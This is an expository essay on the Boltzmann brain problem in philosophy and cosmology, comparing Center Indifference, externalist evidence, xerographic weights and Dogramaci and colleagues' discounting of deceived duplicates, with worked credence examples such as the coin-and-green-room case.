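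In Elga's last version, a mislabelled bottle always carries the label of some real drug, but Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ possible strings, almost all gibberish. Seeing a well-formed description of Labelscramble is therefore overwhelming evidence that you didn't take it, although it is still strong evidence that something is wrong.

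In each version you reach a stable opinion. In an interview on Carroll's podcast, Elga gives a similar example, which he credits to the philosopher Roger White. You point an X-ray machine at its own insides, and the image shows a fried egg. You should conclude that the machine doesn't work and that you don't know what is inside it, not that it runs on a fried egg.

### What indifference leaves you with

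Elga applies the same method to cosmology, comparing a universe too small to contain Boltzmann brains with a large one in which they are the vast majority of your duplicates. If Center Indifference is true, you can give hardly any credence to being an ordinary human *in a large universe*. With 999 Boltzmann brains among 1,000 duplicates, that credence is at most a thousandth, however good the cosmological evidence looks. If the principle is false, you can accept that the universe is large and still be confident that you are human.

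But the other 99.9% doesn't all have to go to the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain. You may be an ordinary human in a small universe that cosmologists are wrong about, or the victim of some other deception. To decide among these possibilities, you need to know how strongly each would lead you to expect the experiences you are having.

According to Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, coherent experiences strongly favour the small universe. Ordinary people have only coherent experiences, but a random brain could have any experience at all, and most possible experiences are chaotic. Suppose there are $N_O$ possible coherent experiences and $N_D$ chaotic ones. In a universe without Boltzmann brains, people have each coherent experience *n* times, so if you are equally likely to be having any of the experiences that occur, the chance of yours is $1/N_O$. Now add *p*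 Boltzmann brains for every possible experience, coherent or chaotic. Yours occurs *n* + *p* times, but the total has grown by much more, and its chance falls by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{p}{n+p} \cdot \frac{N_D}{N_O}.$$

When Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber people, the first fraction is almost 1. If there are a million chaotic experiences for every coherent one, your experience is about a million times more likely in the small universe, which has no Boltzmann brains, than in the large one. If you began with no preference between the two universes, you should therefore favour the small one by a thousand to one, even when the cosmological data would normally favour the large one by a thousand to one. Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argue that the order in our experience counts against our being Boltzmann brains.

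The calculation counts against the large universe as a whole. It doesn't show that you would be human if the universe were large, because a fraction *p*/(*n* + *p*) of the observers with exactly your experience would still be Boltzmann brains.

The argument also depends on treating yourself as a random sample of all observers, including those whose experiences are nothing like yours. Carroll describes an objection to this by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki. Suppose biochemists think there is a 50% chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they do, fewer than 1% of the intelligent observers in the solar system are human. If you treat yourself as a random sample of those observers, being human should make you more than 99% confident that the creatures don't exist, even though nobody has looked for them.

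Carroll avoids this by counting only the observers who have exactly the data you have. You know from your data that you are not a creature on Jupiter, so the number of such creatures no longer matters. But everyone in this group has a coherent experience, so having one is no longer evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains. A defender of Page's calculation therefore has to explain why we should count chaotic brains but not creatures on Jupiter. Elga admits that his model relies on a rule like the Self-Sampling Assumption, and that it isn't clear which rule is right.

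### When the evidence looks too good

Elga also considers evidence for a large universe so strong that an ordinary human in a small universe would almost never come across it. He thinks that even then you shouldn't conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, because you would have to take other strange possibilities seriously. Perhaps everyone you have met is an actor, or you are insane, or alien scientists keep your brain in a vat. Like the person with the pill bottle, you would be confident that something was wrong but not know what.

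Pittard turns this into an improved sceptical argument. Suppose you have read many articles in which respected cosmologists agree that well-supported models imply Superabundance. Before you read them, there were four possibilities:

- *Superabundance.* Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber your other duplicates.
- *Misleading science.* They won't, but cosmologists really do agree that the best models imply it.
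- *Misleading appearances.* They won't, and cosmologists don't agree on this, but at some point you get strong evidence that they do.
- *No concern.* They won't, cosmologists don't agree that they will, and you never get evidence that they do.

Reading the articles rules out the last possibility. If you accept Superabundance, Center Indifference implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. If you accept misleading appearances, you must think that a conspiracy, a hallucination or a very realistic dream has fooled you about what scientists have written, and then you can hardly trust your other beliefs. To avoid scepticism, you have to believe that the science is misleading. Pittard argues that this would be an unreasonable way to treat science if the evidence were strong enough.

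Unlike the traditional argument, this one doesn't require you to believe that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain could have your evidence only if a detailed, coherent set of memories about cosmology formed by chance. The misleading appearances hypothesis covers every other way you might have come to have the same memories, so Pittard thinks it deserves more credence than the Boltzmann brain hypothesis.

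But if you conclude that appearances are misleading, can you still trust the reasoning that led you there? Pittard replies that many deceptions affect your senses or memory but leave your ability to reason intact. That seems right for a simulation that feeds you false news, but it is less convincing for dreams, in which people often reason badly without noticing.

Even someone who starts out strongly opposed to scepticism can face this kind of pressure. Pittard imagines collecting a hundred coins from shops, sofas and fountains and tossing each of them once in an empty wood. They all land tails, which has a probability of $1/2^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. You might reasonably think it more likely that you are dreaming, or that someone is manipulating your senses, even if you would normally dismiss such ideas.

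The more independent mistakes the scientists would have to have made, the more pressure you are under to conclude that you are being deceived. Suppose you give one chance in a trillion to a deception that would make it look as if cosmologists agreed about Superabundance. If their case rests on three independent results, each with one chance in a thousand of being misleading, the chance that all three are misleading is one in a billion, so you should think that the science is misleading. With five such results the chance is one in $10^{15}$, and deception is the more likely explanation.

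Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to create much pressure of this kind, because cosmology is unsettled and some experts doubt the standard model. The evidence would have to become about as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies. It may never do so, because every prediction of Boltzmann brains assumes that space will stay as it is for an unimaginably long time. The number of independent results matters only if they don't share an assumption that might be false. Astronomers could be right about everything they have observed and wrong about the future of space. You can believe that science is misleading in this mild way without distrusting it in general.

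### Boltzmann bubbles

Most of these replies assume that the alternative to an ordinary life is a short-lived brain with random contents. Chen, in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, describes a larger kind of fluctuation, a *Boltzmann bubble*, whose inhabitants have bodies, coherent experiences and a real world around them.

Chen begins by asking why entropy was lower in the past. The usual answer is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. If the universe lasts long enough to produce many duplicates of us, this isn't enough, and we must also assume that we are living in its first era, before its entropy reached a maximum. Chen points out that someone could instead make a rival assumption of the same form, that we live in a fluctuation that produced the whole world as it is now, including football stadiums, Jupiter and the Milky Way.

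Since both assumptions fit the present state of the world equally well, our evidence can't favour either. But under the rival assumption, entropy would increase in both directions in time from the moment of the fluctuation, so five years ago you would have looked older than you do now, and photographs of you as a child would show scenes that never happened.

A believer in such a bubble would seem to face the self-undermining objection, since the experiments that support modern physics would never have happened either. Chen answers by making the bubble bigger. Suppose its entropy was lowest 500 years ago, and everything since then happened as the history books describe. Then only our beliefs about earlier times are false, and someone who accepts this theory still has good evidence for the physics behind it, because every experiment since the scientific revolution was real.

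Chen sees no justification for preferring a bubble with 14 billion years of normal history, even if it would be more pleasant to believe in one. Each extra year of order makes a fluctuation enormously less likely, so bubbles with 500 years of history far outnumber all the longer ones put together. If the bubble theory and the ordinary theory are about equally simple, you should split your credence roughly evenly between them and be about 50% confident that most of your beliefs about what happened more than 500 years ago are false.

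We can reasonably doubt that they are equally simple. Chen defines the contents of a bubble as whatever an ordinary history would have produced, and the only reason for choosing 500 years is to protect our evidence. Chen replies that it is just as arbitrary to assume that we live in the first era.

Center Indifference doesn't support the bubble theory, though. By Carroll's formula, a fluctuation with just the mass of the Earth has a probability of about $e^{-10^{94}}$, so bubbles are far rarer than brains. A person who assigned equal probability to being each of her duplicates would conclude that she was a lone brain. To believe that she lives in a bubble, she has to give extra weight to the duplicates in bubbles.

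### Permission to think you are human

On Adlam's view, no rule fixes these weights, because no physical process selects whether you are a human being or a matching Boltzmann brain. This is an objection to step 2 of the traditional argument. You may accept that 999 of your 1,000 duplicates are Boltzmann brains and still be 99.9% confident that you are the human.

Adlam also gives a practical reason for leaning this way. Suppose someone offers you a bet on whether you are a Boltzmann brain. Most Boltzmann brains last only a moment, so they could never spend their winnings, like the red-haired duplicate who is about to die. If you and your duplicates care only about winnings that somebody can enjoy, you will all bet that you are human.

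This is a good reason to bet that you are human, but not to believe it. A Boltzmann brain doesn't live long enough to use money, but if it believes it is human, its belief is still false. The reason also doesn't apply to Chen's bubbles, whose inhabitants have a normal future and can spend what they win. So if you care equally about everyone who can spend their winnings, you should take the possibility of being in a bubble into account when you bet.

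On Adlam's view, you may also be 99.9% confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, but this confidence is open to the self-undermining objection. If you first settle your credences in worlds, accept the large universe, and then divide your credence in it equally among your duplicates, you will end up doubting the evidence that led you to accept it. You can avoid this by giving the Boltzmann brains very little weight or by giving up the cosmology. So even if nothing about your duplicates determines how you should weight them, your other beliefs may limit your choice.

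### Evidence that a duplicate lacks

Another way to resist step 2 also appeals to your causal history, but for a different purpose. On *externalist* theories of evidence, associated especially with Timothy Williamson, your evidence can include facts about your surroundings and not just how things seem to you. Elga gives an example in his conversation with Carroll. If you see an apple in front of you, your evidence may be that there is an apple there. A Boltzmann brain with the same experience has no apple, so it has weaker evidence, even though neither of you could tell the difference from the inside.

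Like the person whose hands are part of her evidence, you can then keep Center Indifference in Builes's wording and still assign zero credence to being one of the 999 Boltzmann brains. A lone brain in empty space could not have evidence that includes an apple, or a conversation it really had this morning.

Adlam's view leads to the same confidence for a different reason. Adlam thinks your history doesn't settle which of the duplicates you are, so you are free to choose your credence. An externalist thinks your history gives you evidence that does settle it. On that view, if you are human, you should be confident that you are, and a neighbour who is only 50% confident is making a mistake, whereas Adlam would not call either of you mistaken.

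*Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, a post on an online forum, makes a similar argument about what beliefs refer to. Suppose a piece of paper forms by chance in empty space with the words "Barack Obama" on it. Those words don't refer to the former president, though they would if a reporter had typed them after interviewing him. Similarly, your beliefs about Obama are about a particular man because a chain of causes connects you to him. A Boltzmann brain in the same state has no such connection, so it has no beliefs about Obama. The post concludes that if you can know things the brain can't even think about, you and the brain don't have the same evidence.

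Commenters on the post objected that a difference the brain can't detect can't help it reason. A Boltzmann brain that followed the same rule would wrongly rule out being a Boltzmann brain. The author replied that a Boltzmann brain can't follow the rule, because the rule mentions things it can't refer to. The reply may be correct about language, but it doesn't remove the worry, because you would have the same impression whether you had evidence about Obama or only seemed to.

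Externalists can accept this and say that you may have good evidence without being able to prove that you have it. This is reasonable for ordinary illusions, since the mere possibility of a convincing hologram doesn't stop you from knowing that there is an apple on the table. The position is harder to defend if you learn that nearly everyone with your experiences is seeing something unreal, as Bostrom argued about the sight of your hands.

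Pittard mentions a more radical form of externalism, which applies to consciousness itself. If experiences depend on a brain's past or its surroundings, a random brain may not have experiences like yours, in which case Superabundance is false. But then two brains in exactly the same physical state could feel different things because of events long ago or far away, which Pittard finds implausible.

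Even if externalism about evidence rules out lone brains, Boltzmann bubbles are harder to exclude. Somebody in a bubble with 500 years of history sees real apples and has real conversations, and her beliefs about Obama are about a real man. Your evidence rules out being in her position only if it includes the fact that your past goes back to the Big Bang. Elga thinks that only a very extreme externalist could claim to have such evidence. Chen adds that if we could have it about events 14 billion years ago without relying on any theory, and the laws of physics treat past and future alike, we should be able to have the same kind of evidence about events 14 billion years from now, which nobody thinks we have.

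## Unequal credences: discounting duplicates who are deceived

An externalist can trust her eyes because she thinks her evidence is better than a Boltzmann brain's. Other philosophers and physicists accept that a human and a Boltzmann brain have the same evidence, but argue that someone with that evidence can still have good reason to give more credence to being the human. They reject Center Indifference without accepting Adlam's view that any way of dividing credence among duplicates is as rational as any other.

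### Weights that come with the theory

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, consider a universe so large that it contains several exact copies of our data, meaning every record and memory that humanity has. Given a complete theory of this universe, we could work out what will happen next to each copy. We still couldn't predict what *we* will see, because the theory leaves open which copy is ours, and this would be so even if its laws were fully deterministic. We need a further assumption, a set of weights $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ that add up to 1, where $\xi_i$ is the probability that we are copy *i*. Srednicki and Hartle call these weights the *xerographic distribution*, after the process used in photocopiers. The probability that we will see some result *q* is then

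$$P(\text{we see } q) = \sum_i \xi_i \, P(\text{copy } i \text{ sees } q).$$

The weights dropped out of this sum for the physicist who watched radioactive atoms decay, because the chance was the same in every laboratory. The weights matter when the copies have different futures.

*The Xerographic Distribution* (Srednicki and Hartle 2010) treats equal weights, the obvious choice, as an assumption that we should test together with the theory. It considers a theory on which one ordinary observer and a large number of Boltzmann brains have our data. If we weight them all equally, we should expect the next few seconds to be nothing like the past. The world then carries on as usual, so the combination of this theory and equal weights fails. If we give the brains no weight, the same theory predicts that the world will carry on, and it passes the test.

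The test is weaker than it looks because, like Carroll's scientist, we would only remember having run it, and most observers with that memory would be Boltzmann brains. Its result is evidence only if we trust our memories, which amounts to giving the brains no weight. Srednicki and Hartle call this choice a "working assumption" and think all of science depends on it.

A smaller universe without Boltzmann brains would also pass the test. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) notes more generally that different theories, combined with different weights, can lead to the same prediction. An observation can therefore count against a combination of theory and weights without showing which of the two to change.

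In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) object that without equal weights we could hardly rule out any theory. They can be illustrated with a toy model from Srednicki and Hartle's earlier paper, in which a universe goes through ten eras, each with one observer. One theory says the sky is red in all ten eras, and another says it is red in only two. You see a red sky. If you treat yourself as a random one of the ten observers, this favours the all-red theory by five to one. If you put all the weight on observers who see red, both theories make your observation certain, so it favours neither. Someone who chooses the weights after looking at the sky can therefore protect any theory with at least one red era.

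Azhar and colleagues conclude that you should make predictions as if you were chosen at random from the observers who share all your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. They argue that if the theory is true, this gives the highest expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. Like the argument from accuracy, this argument gives every observer equal weight from the start. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) adds that, within a fixed model, no weights make our existing data more probable than equal weights over a suitable class do. So people who want unequal weights need a reason other than a good fit with the data.

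### An argument its authors gave up

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, argued that equal credence leads to absurd conclusions, which would be a reason to reject it. Let *H* be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Under equal credence, you should be more confident that you are a Boltzmann brain if *H* is true than if it is false. They added the seemingly safe premise that, supposing you are a Boltzmann brain, your credence in *H* should be below 1/2. A Boltzmann brain's experiences are random, so they give it no evidence about the universe, and *H* was very improbable to begin with.

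But if *H* makes it more probable that you are a Boltzmann brain, then being an ordinary observer makes *H* less probable. Whatever your evidence, your credence in *H*, supposing that you are an ordinary observer, should then be even lower than the earlier figure, which was already below 1/2. Even if you supposed that your eyes were working perfectly and saw a universe full of Boltzmann brains, you would not be allowed to believe that they existed.

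Pittard replies that the same reasoning fails in a case that has nothing to do with self-location. A supercomputer runs a virtual world where some inhabitants have reliable beliefs and others have random ones. You pick an inhabitant by lot and learn what it believes. Everyone agrees that you should be more confident that its beliefs are random if nearly all the inhabitants with those beliefs have them at random. If we add the premise that looked safe, it follows that the inhabitant's beliefs could never convince you that most inhabitants who share them have them at random, even if you supposed the inhabitant to be perfectly reliable. That is also absurd, so the premise must be wrong.

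It goes wrong because *H* is only about brains with *your* evidence. Suppose you draw 1,000 brains at random from all the brains in history with coherent experiences, and a machine that counts the Boltzmann brains among them displays 1,000. Suppose also that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by a thousand to one. An ordinary observer with a working machine would get this reading less than once in $10^{3000}$ attempts. A Boltzmann brain that seems to see a reading is as likely to see 1,000 as any other number from 0 to 1,000. If any brain has this experience, it is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, so *H* is almost certainly true even though Boltzmann brains are rare.

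If Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers by about a thousand to one, they make up only about 73% of the expected number of brains with that reading, whereas *H* requires 99%. Pittard's reply still works if brains are so sparse that probably only one has the reading, since there is then a 73% chance that every brain with it is a Boltzmann brain.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield have since accepted the criticism in a 2026 draft written with Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They concede that two of the arguments have questionable assumptions, and that the third derives only the kind of scepticism they already expected from equal credence. That scepticism is now their reason for looking for an alternative.

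### Trusting yourself but not your duplicates

Under equal credence, you can trust yourself only if you also trust most of your duplicates. Dogramaci and colleagues point out that the usual replies to scepticism give you, at most, reason to trust yourself. One reply is that you may trust your senses because you couldn't inquire into anything otherwise, but you can still inquire if a stranger is a brain in a vat. Another is that an argument that you are deceived undermines the reasoning you need to follow it, but an argument that the stranger is deceived does not. Some philosophers hold that we have practical reasons to believe that we are undeceived, or that nobody can believe the opposite about herself, but neither gives you a reason to trust the stranger.

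To separate the two kinds of trust, Dogramaci and colleagues put a bias into the ur-prior, which assigns a probability to every centre in every possible world. To find your current credences, you rule out the centres that don't fit your present evidence and rescale the rest, regardless of what you believed yesterday. Under their principle of *Center Bias*, an undeceived centre gets more probability than a deceived centre in the same world, and two centres of the same kind get equal probability. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets the size of the bias. If it is 0.1, a deceived centre gets a tenth as much probability as an undeceived one.

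The rule compares all the centres in a world, even centres on people whose experiences are nothing alike. A more modest rule would compare only centres with the same evidence, but it would do little about worlds where Boltzmann brains have your evidence and no human does. Even the full rule does nothing about a world where every observer is a Boltzmann brain.

The illustrative discount of 0.1 is far too mild for cosmology. If 999 of your 1,000 duplicates are Boltzmann brains, it leaves you with a credence of 1/(1 + 99.9), or about 1%, that you are the human. To be 99% confident, you would need a discount of 1/98,901. In Carroll's long-lived universe, Boltzmann brains outnumber everyone else by a factor with more than $10^{121}$ digits, so the discount would have to be smaller than 1 divided by that factor, which is practically the same as giving the brains no weight.

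### A fair coin and a green room

The bias causes trouble even in a world where only two people ever exist. On Monday, an undeceived woman sits in a green room. She dies that night, and then a fair coin is tossed. On Tuesday, a second woman comes into existence. If the coin landed heads, she is deceived, because her room is white but green light makes it look green. If it landed tails, she is undeceived and her room is green.

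On the self-sampling version of the view, each world keeps the probability of 1/2 that the coin gives it, and the people in that world share it out. With a discount of 0.1, the two women in the heads world divide their half in the ratio of ten to one, so Monday gets 20/44 and Tuesday gets 2/44. In the tails world each woman gets 11/44. Suppose the woman in the room now learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads should be

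$$\frac{20/44}{20/44 + 11/44} = \frac{20}{31} \approx 0.65.$$

She is 65% confident that a fair coin will land heads, although nobody has tossed it yet. She is now wondering only how tonight's toss will go, no longer which duplicate she is, and a doctor outside the room can wonder about the toss too. If we ran the experiment a thousand times, the coin would land heads about half the time, and every one of the women would have been too confident of heads.

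If the Monday room is red and the Tuesday rooms look green, she will reach the same 65% by looking at her room, without being told the day.

For a discount of *d*, her credence in heads on Monday is 2/(3 + *d*). With no discount (*d* = 1) this is 1/2, as it should be. If *d* is 0, it is 2/3, and the deceived woman drops out of the calculation. The case is then the same as Sleeping Beauty, where someone who starts with 1/2 and updates in the usual way also reaches 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Carroll, introducing Elga on his podcast Mindscape, sided with 1/2 in a coin puzzle of this sort, but added that smart people disagree.

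We could instead insist that she be 50% confident in heads on Monday. The Monday centres in the two worlds must then get equal ur-prior probability. But the other centre in the tails world has full weight, while the one in the heads world is discounted, so the ur-prior for heads comes to 1.1/3.1, or about 35%. That is a strange probability to give a fair coin before she has any evidence.

### Room for not existing

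Both problems arise because the centres in each world must share all of that world's probability. Dogramaci and colleagues adapt a device from Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell that removes this requirement. Each world also gets a *null centre*, which represents the possibility that the world is actual and you don't exist in it. Let *N* be the largest number of people in any of the worlds, here 2. An undeceived centre gets 1/*N* of its world's probability, a deceived one gets that amount times the discount, and the null centre gets the rest.

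| Possibility | Self-sampling | With a null centre |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday, undeceived | 20/44 | 10/40 |
| Heads, Tuesday, deceived | 2/44 | 1/40 |
| Heads, you don't exist | none | 9/40 |
| Tails, Monday, undeceived | 11/44 | 10/40 |
| Tails, Tuesday, undeceived | 11/44 | 10/40 |
| Tails, you don't exist | none | 0 |

Heads and tails now each have a total credence of 1/2, and her credence in heads is still 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. The same method gives Beauty a credence in heads of 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

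The price is that your own existence becomes evidence. Before the woman knows what day it is, she can rule out the null centres, which leaves 11/31, or about 35%, for heads. Dogramaci and colleagues give a simpler example with two equally probable worlds, one containing two deceived people and the other a single undeceived one. With a discount of 0.1, learning that you exist should make you 5/6 confident that you are in the world with the undeceived person. (The draft prints the 5/6 for the other world by mistake.)

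In cosmology this can make matters worse. Suppose you are undecided between a small universe that contains one human with your evidence and a large one that also contains 999 matching Boltzmann brains. If each brain gets a tenth of the human's weight, the fact that you exist favours the large universe by about 101 to 1, and you end up about 98% confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. Only a much smaller weight for each brain prevents this.

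### Opening your eyes

The rule has another problem, which the null centre doesn't solve. It can change your credence even when you see exactly what you expected. You are sitting with your eyes closed, and you know that you will see a red wall when you open them. There is a 1% chance that trick lighting will make a wall of another colour look red. If the lighting is a trick, you will be deceived only after you open your eyes, so the rule discounts only the later centre. Your credence in the trick therefore falls from 1% to about 0.1% when you open your eyes.

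This violates *Reflection*, the principle that if you are certain what your rational credence will be later, you should already have it now. People who answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty also violate it, but that puzzle involves erasing someone's memory, and here you only look at a wall. You could also make yourself more confident that the lighting is normal just by opening your eyes. Yet if a thousand people sat in rooms like yours, about ten would be looking at trick lighting, whatever they believed.

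Comparing only centres with the same evidence would avoid this case, since you have no duplicate in the room. But suppose Harry and Sally are duplicates lying with their eyes closed, and both know that Harry is about to hallucinate a red room and Sally is about to see a real one. Nobody is deceived yet, so each should be 50% confident of being Sally. Once they open their eyes, each should be about 91% confident of being Sally, even though each has seen only the red they expected.

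Dogramaci and colleagues consider discounting whole people instead of moments. Harry would then count for less from the beginning, and nothing would change when he opened his eyes. But suppose a fair coin will decide whether both of them die with their eyes still closed (heads) or live to see the red rooms (tails). Harry is deceived at some point only if the coin lands tails, so the rule discounts him only in that world. With a discount of 0.1 and null centres, both should be about 65% confident that they are about to die.

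Beliefs about the future raise the same difficulty. In the draft's last example, Eve has one chance in 100 million of suddenly vaporising. If we count her as deceived in the world where that happens, because she expects to go on living, she should put her probability of vaporising at about one in a billion.

### Who counts as deceived?

We could block some of these results by denying that the people in them are really deceived, but that requires a definition of deception. Suppose you are blindfolded in a white room and press a button that you know will switch on a red light. You take the blindfold off and the wall looks red, as you expected. If a mismatch between appearance and reality is enough for deception, the rule discounts your actual situation, and you may end up confident that the wall really is red.

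It seems better to call someone deceived when the credences that are rational on her evidence are far from the truth. But this is circular, because the ur-prior determines which credences are rational, and we need to know who is deceived to set the ur-prior. We could avoid the circularity by first working out which credences would be rational if duplicates got equal credence. A Boltzmann brain with your evidence would then be unsure about nearly everything outside itself, so its credences wouldn't be very inaccurate, and the rule would hardly discount it.

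Another option is to favour observers who live in the universe's early era, without referring to deception. Dogramaci and colleagues mention this brute-force solution but don't recommend it. A definition based on deception also has odd effects in Chen's Boltzmann bubbles, where it discounts astronomers, who have false beliefs about the distant past, but perhaps not farmers who have never thought about cosmology.

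### Whether the bias is better grounded than indifference

No process assigns you to one duplicate or another, so the discount can't be a guess about such a process. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* raises a related objection, using Builes's argument that nothing could favour one duplicate over another. Maggiani would rather treat the standard cosmological model as reliable only over a limited range of times, as physicists do with theories that break down at very short distances. We would then have no reason to trust the model's prediction of Boltzmann brains.

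A defender of the discount can answer that most of us already reject the idea that we are brains in vats without knowing of any process that makes it unlikely. But in that case we are comparing different worlds, and can at least say that a world without a mad scientist is simpler. Among duplicates in one world, only the reasons for self-trust remain. These reasons are real, and they explain why someone might favour the human, which Adlam's view treats as a matter of taste. But they don't fix the size of the discount, so 0.1 is as arbitrary as any other figure, while equal credence at least gives a definite number.

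Every duplicate also has these reasons to trust itself. If 999 of 1,000 duplicates are Boltzmann brains and all 1,000 trust themselves, 999 are confidently wrong. If they all follow Center Indifference, those 999 are nearly right, but the one human doubts everything she has learned. Which rule is better depends on whether we want as many duplicates as possible to be right or want the human to be able to do science, and neither rule is the rational one independently of that goal.

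A process does settle the outcomes in the coin and red wall cases, and the discount gets them wrong. A more defensible bias would leave each world with the probability that the process gives it, and use the discount only to divide that world's probability among the people in it. The woman would then stay at 50% on Monday, and your credence in trick lighting would stay at 1%. This is Adlam's method of setting credences in worlds first, and it has the same drawback as before, that you must give up the usual way of updating.

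No choice of ur-prior avoids that problem. Dogramaci and colleagues imagine a coin toss that produces one person who sees green and one who sees red, however the coin lands. The person who sees red is deceived only if it lands heads. On the worlds-first method, neither colour should change your credence in heads, since somebody sees each colour either way. But the discount reduces the weight on the red centre in the heads world and leaves the other three centres unchanged. If seeing green doesn't change your credence in heads, seeing red must lower it.
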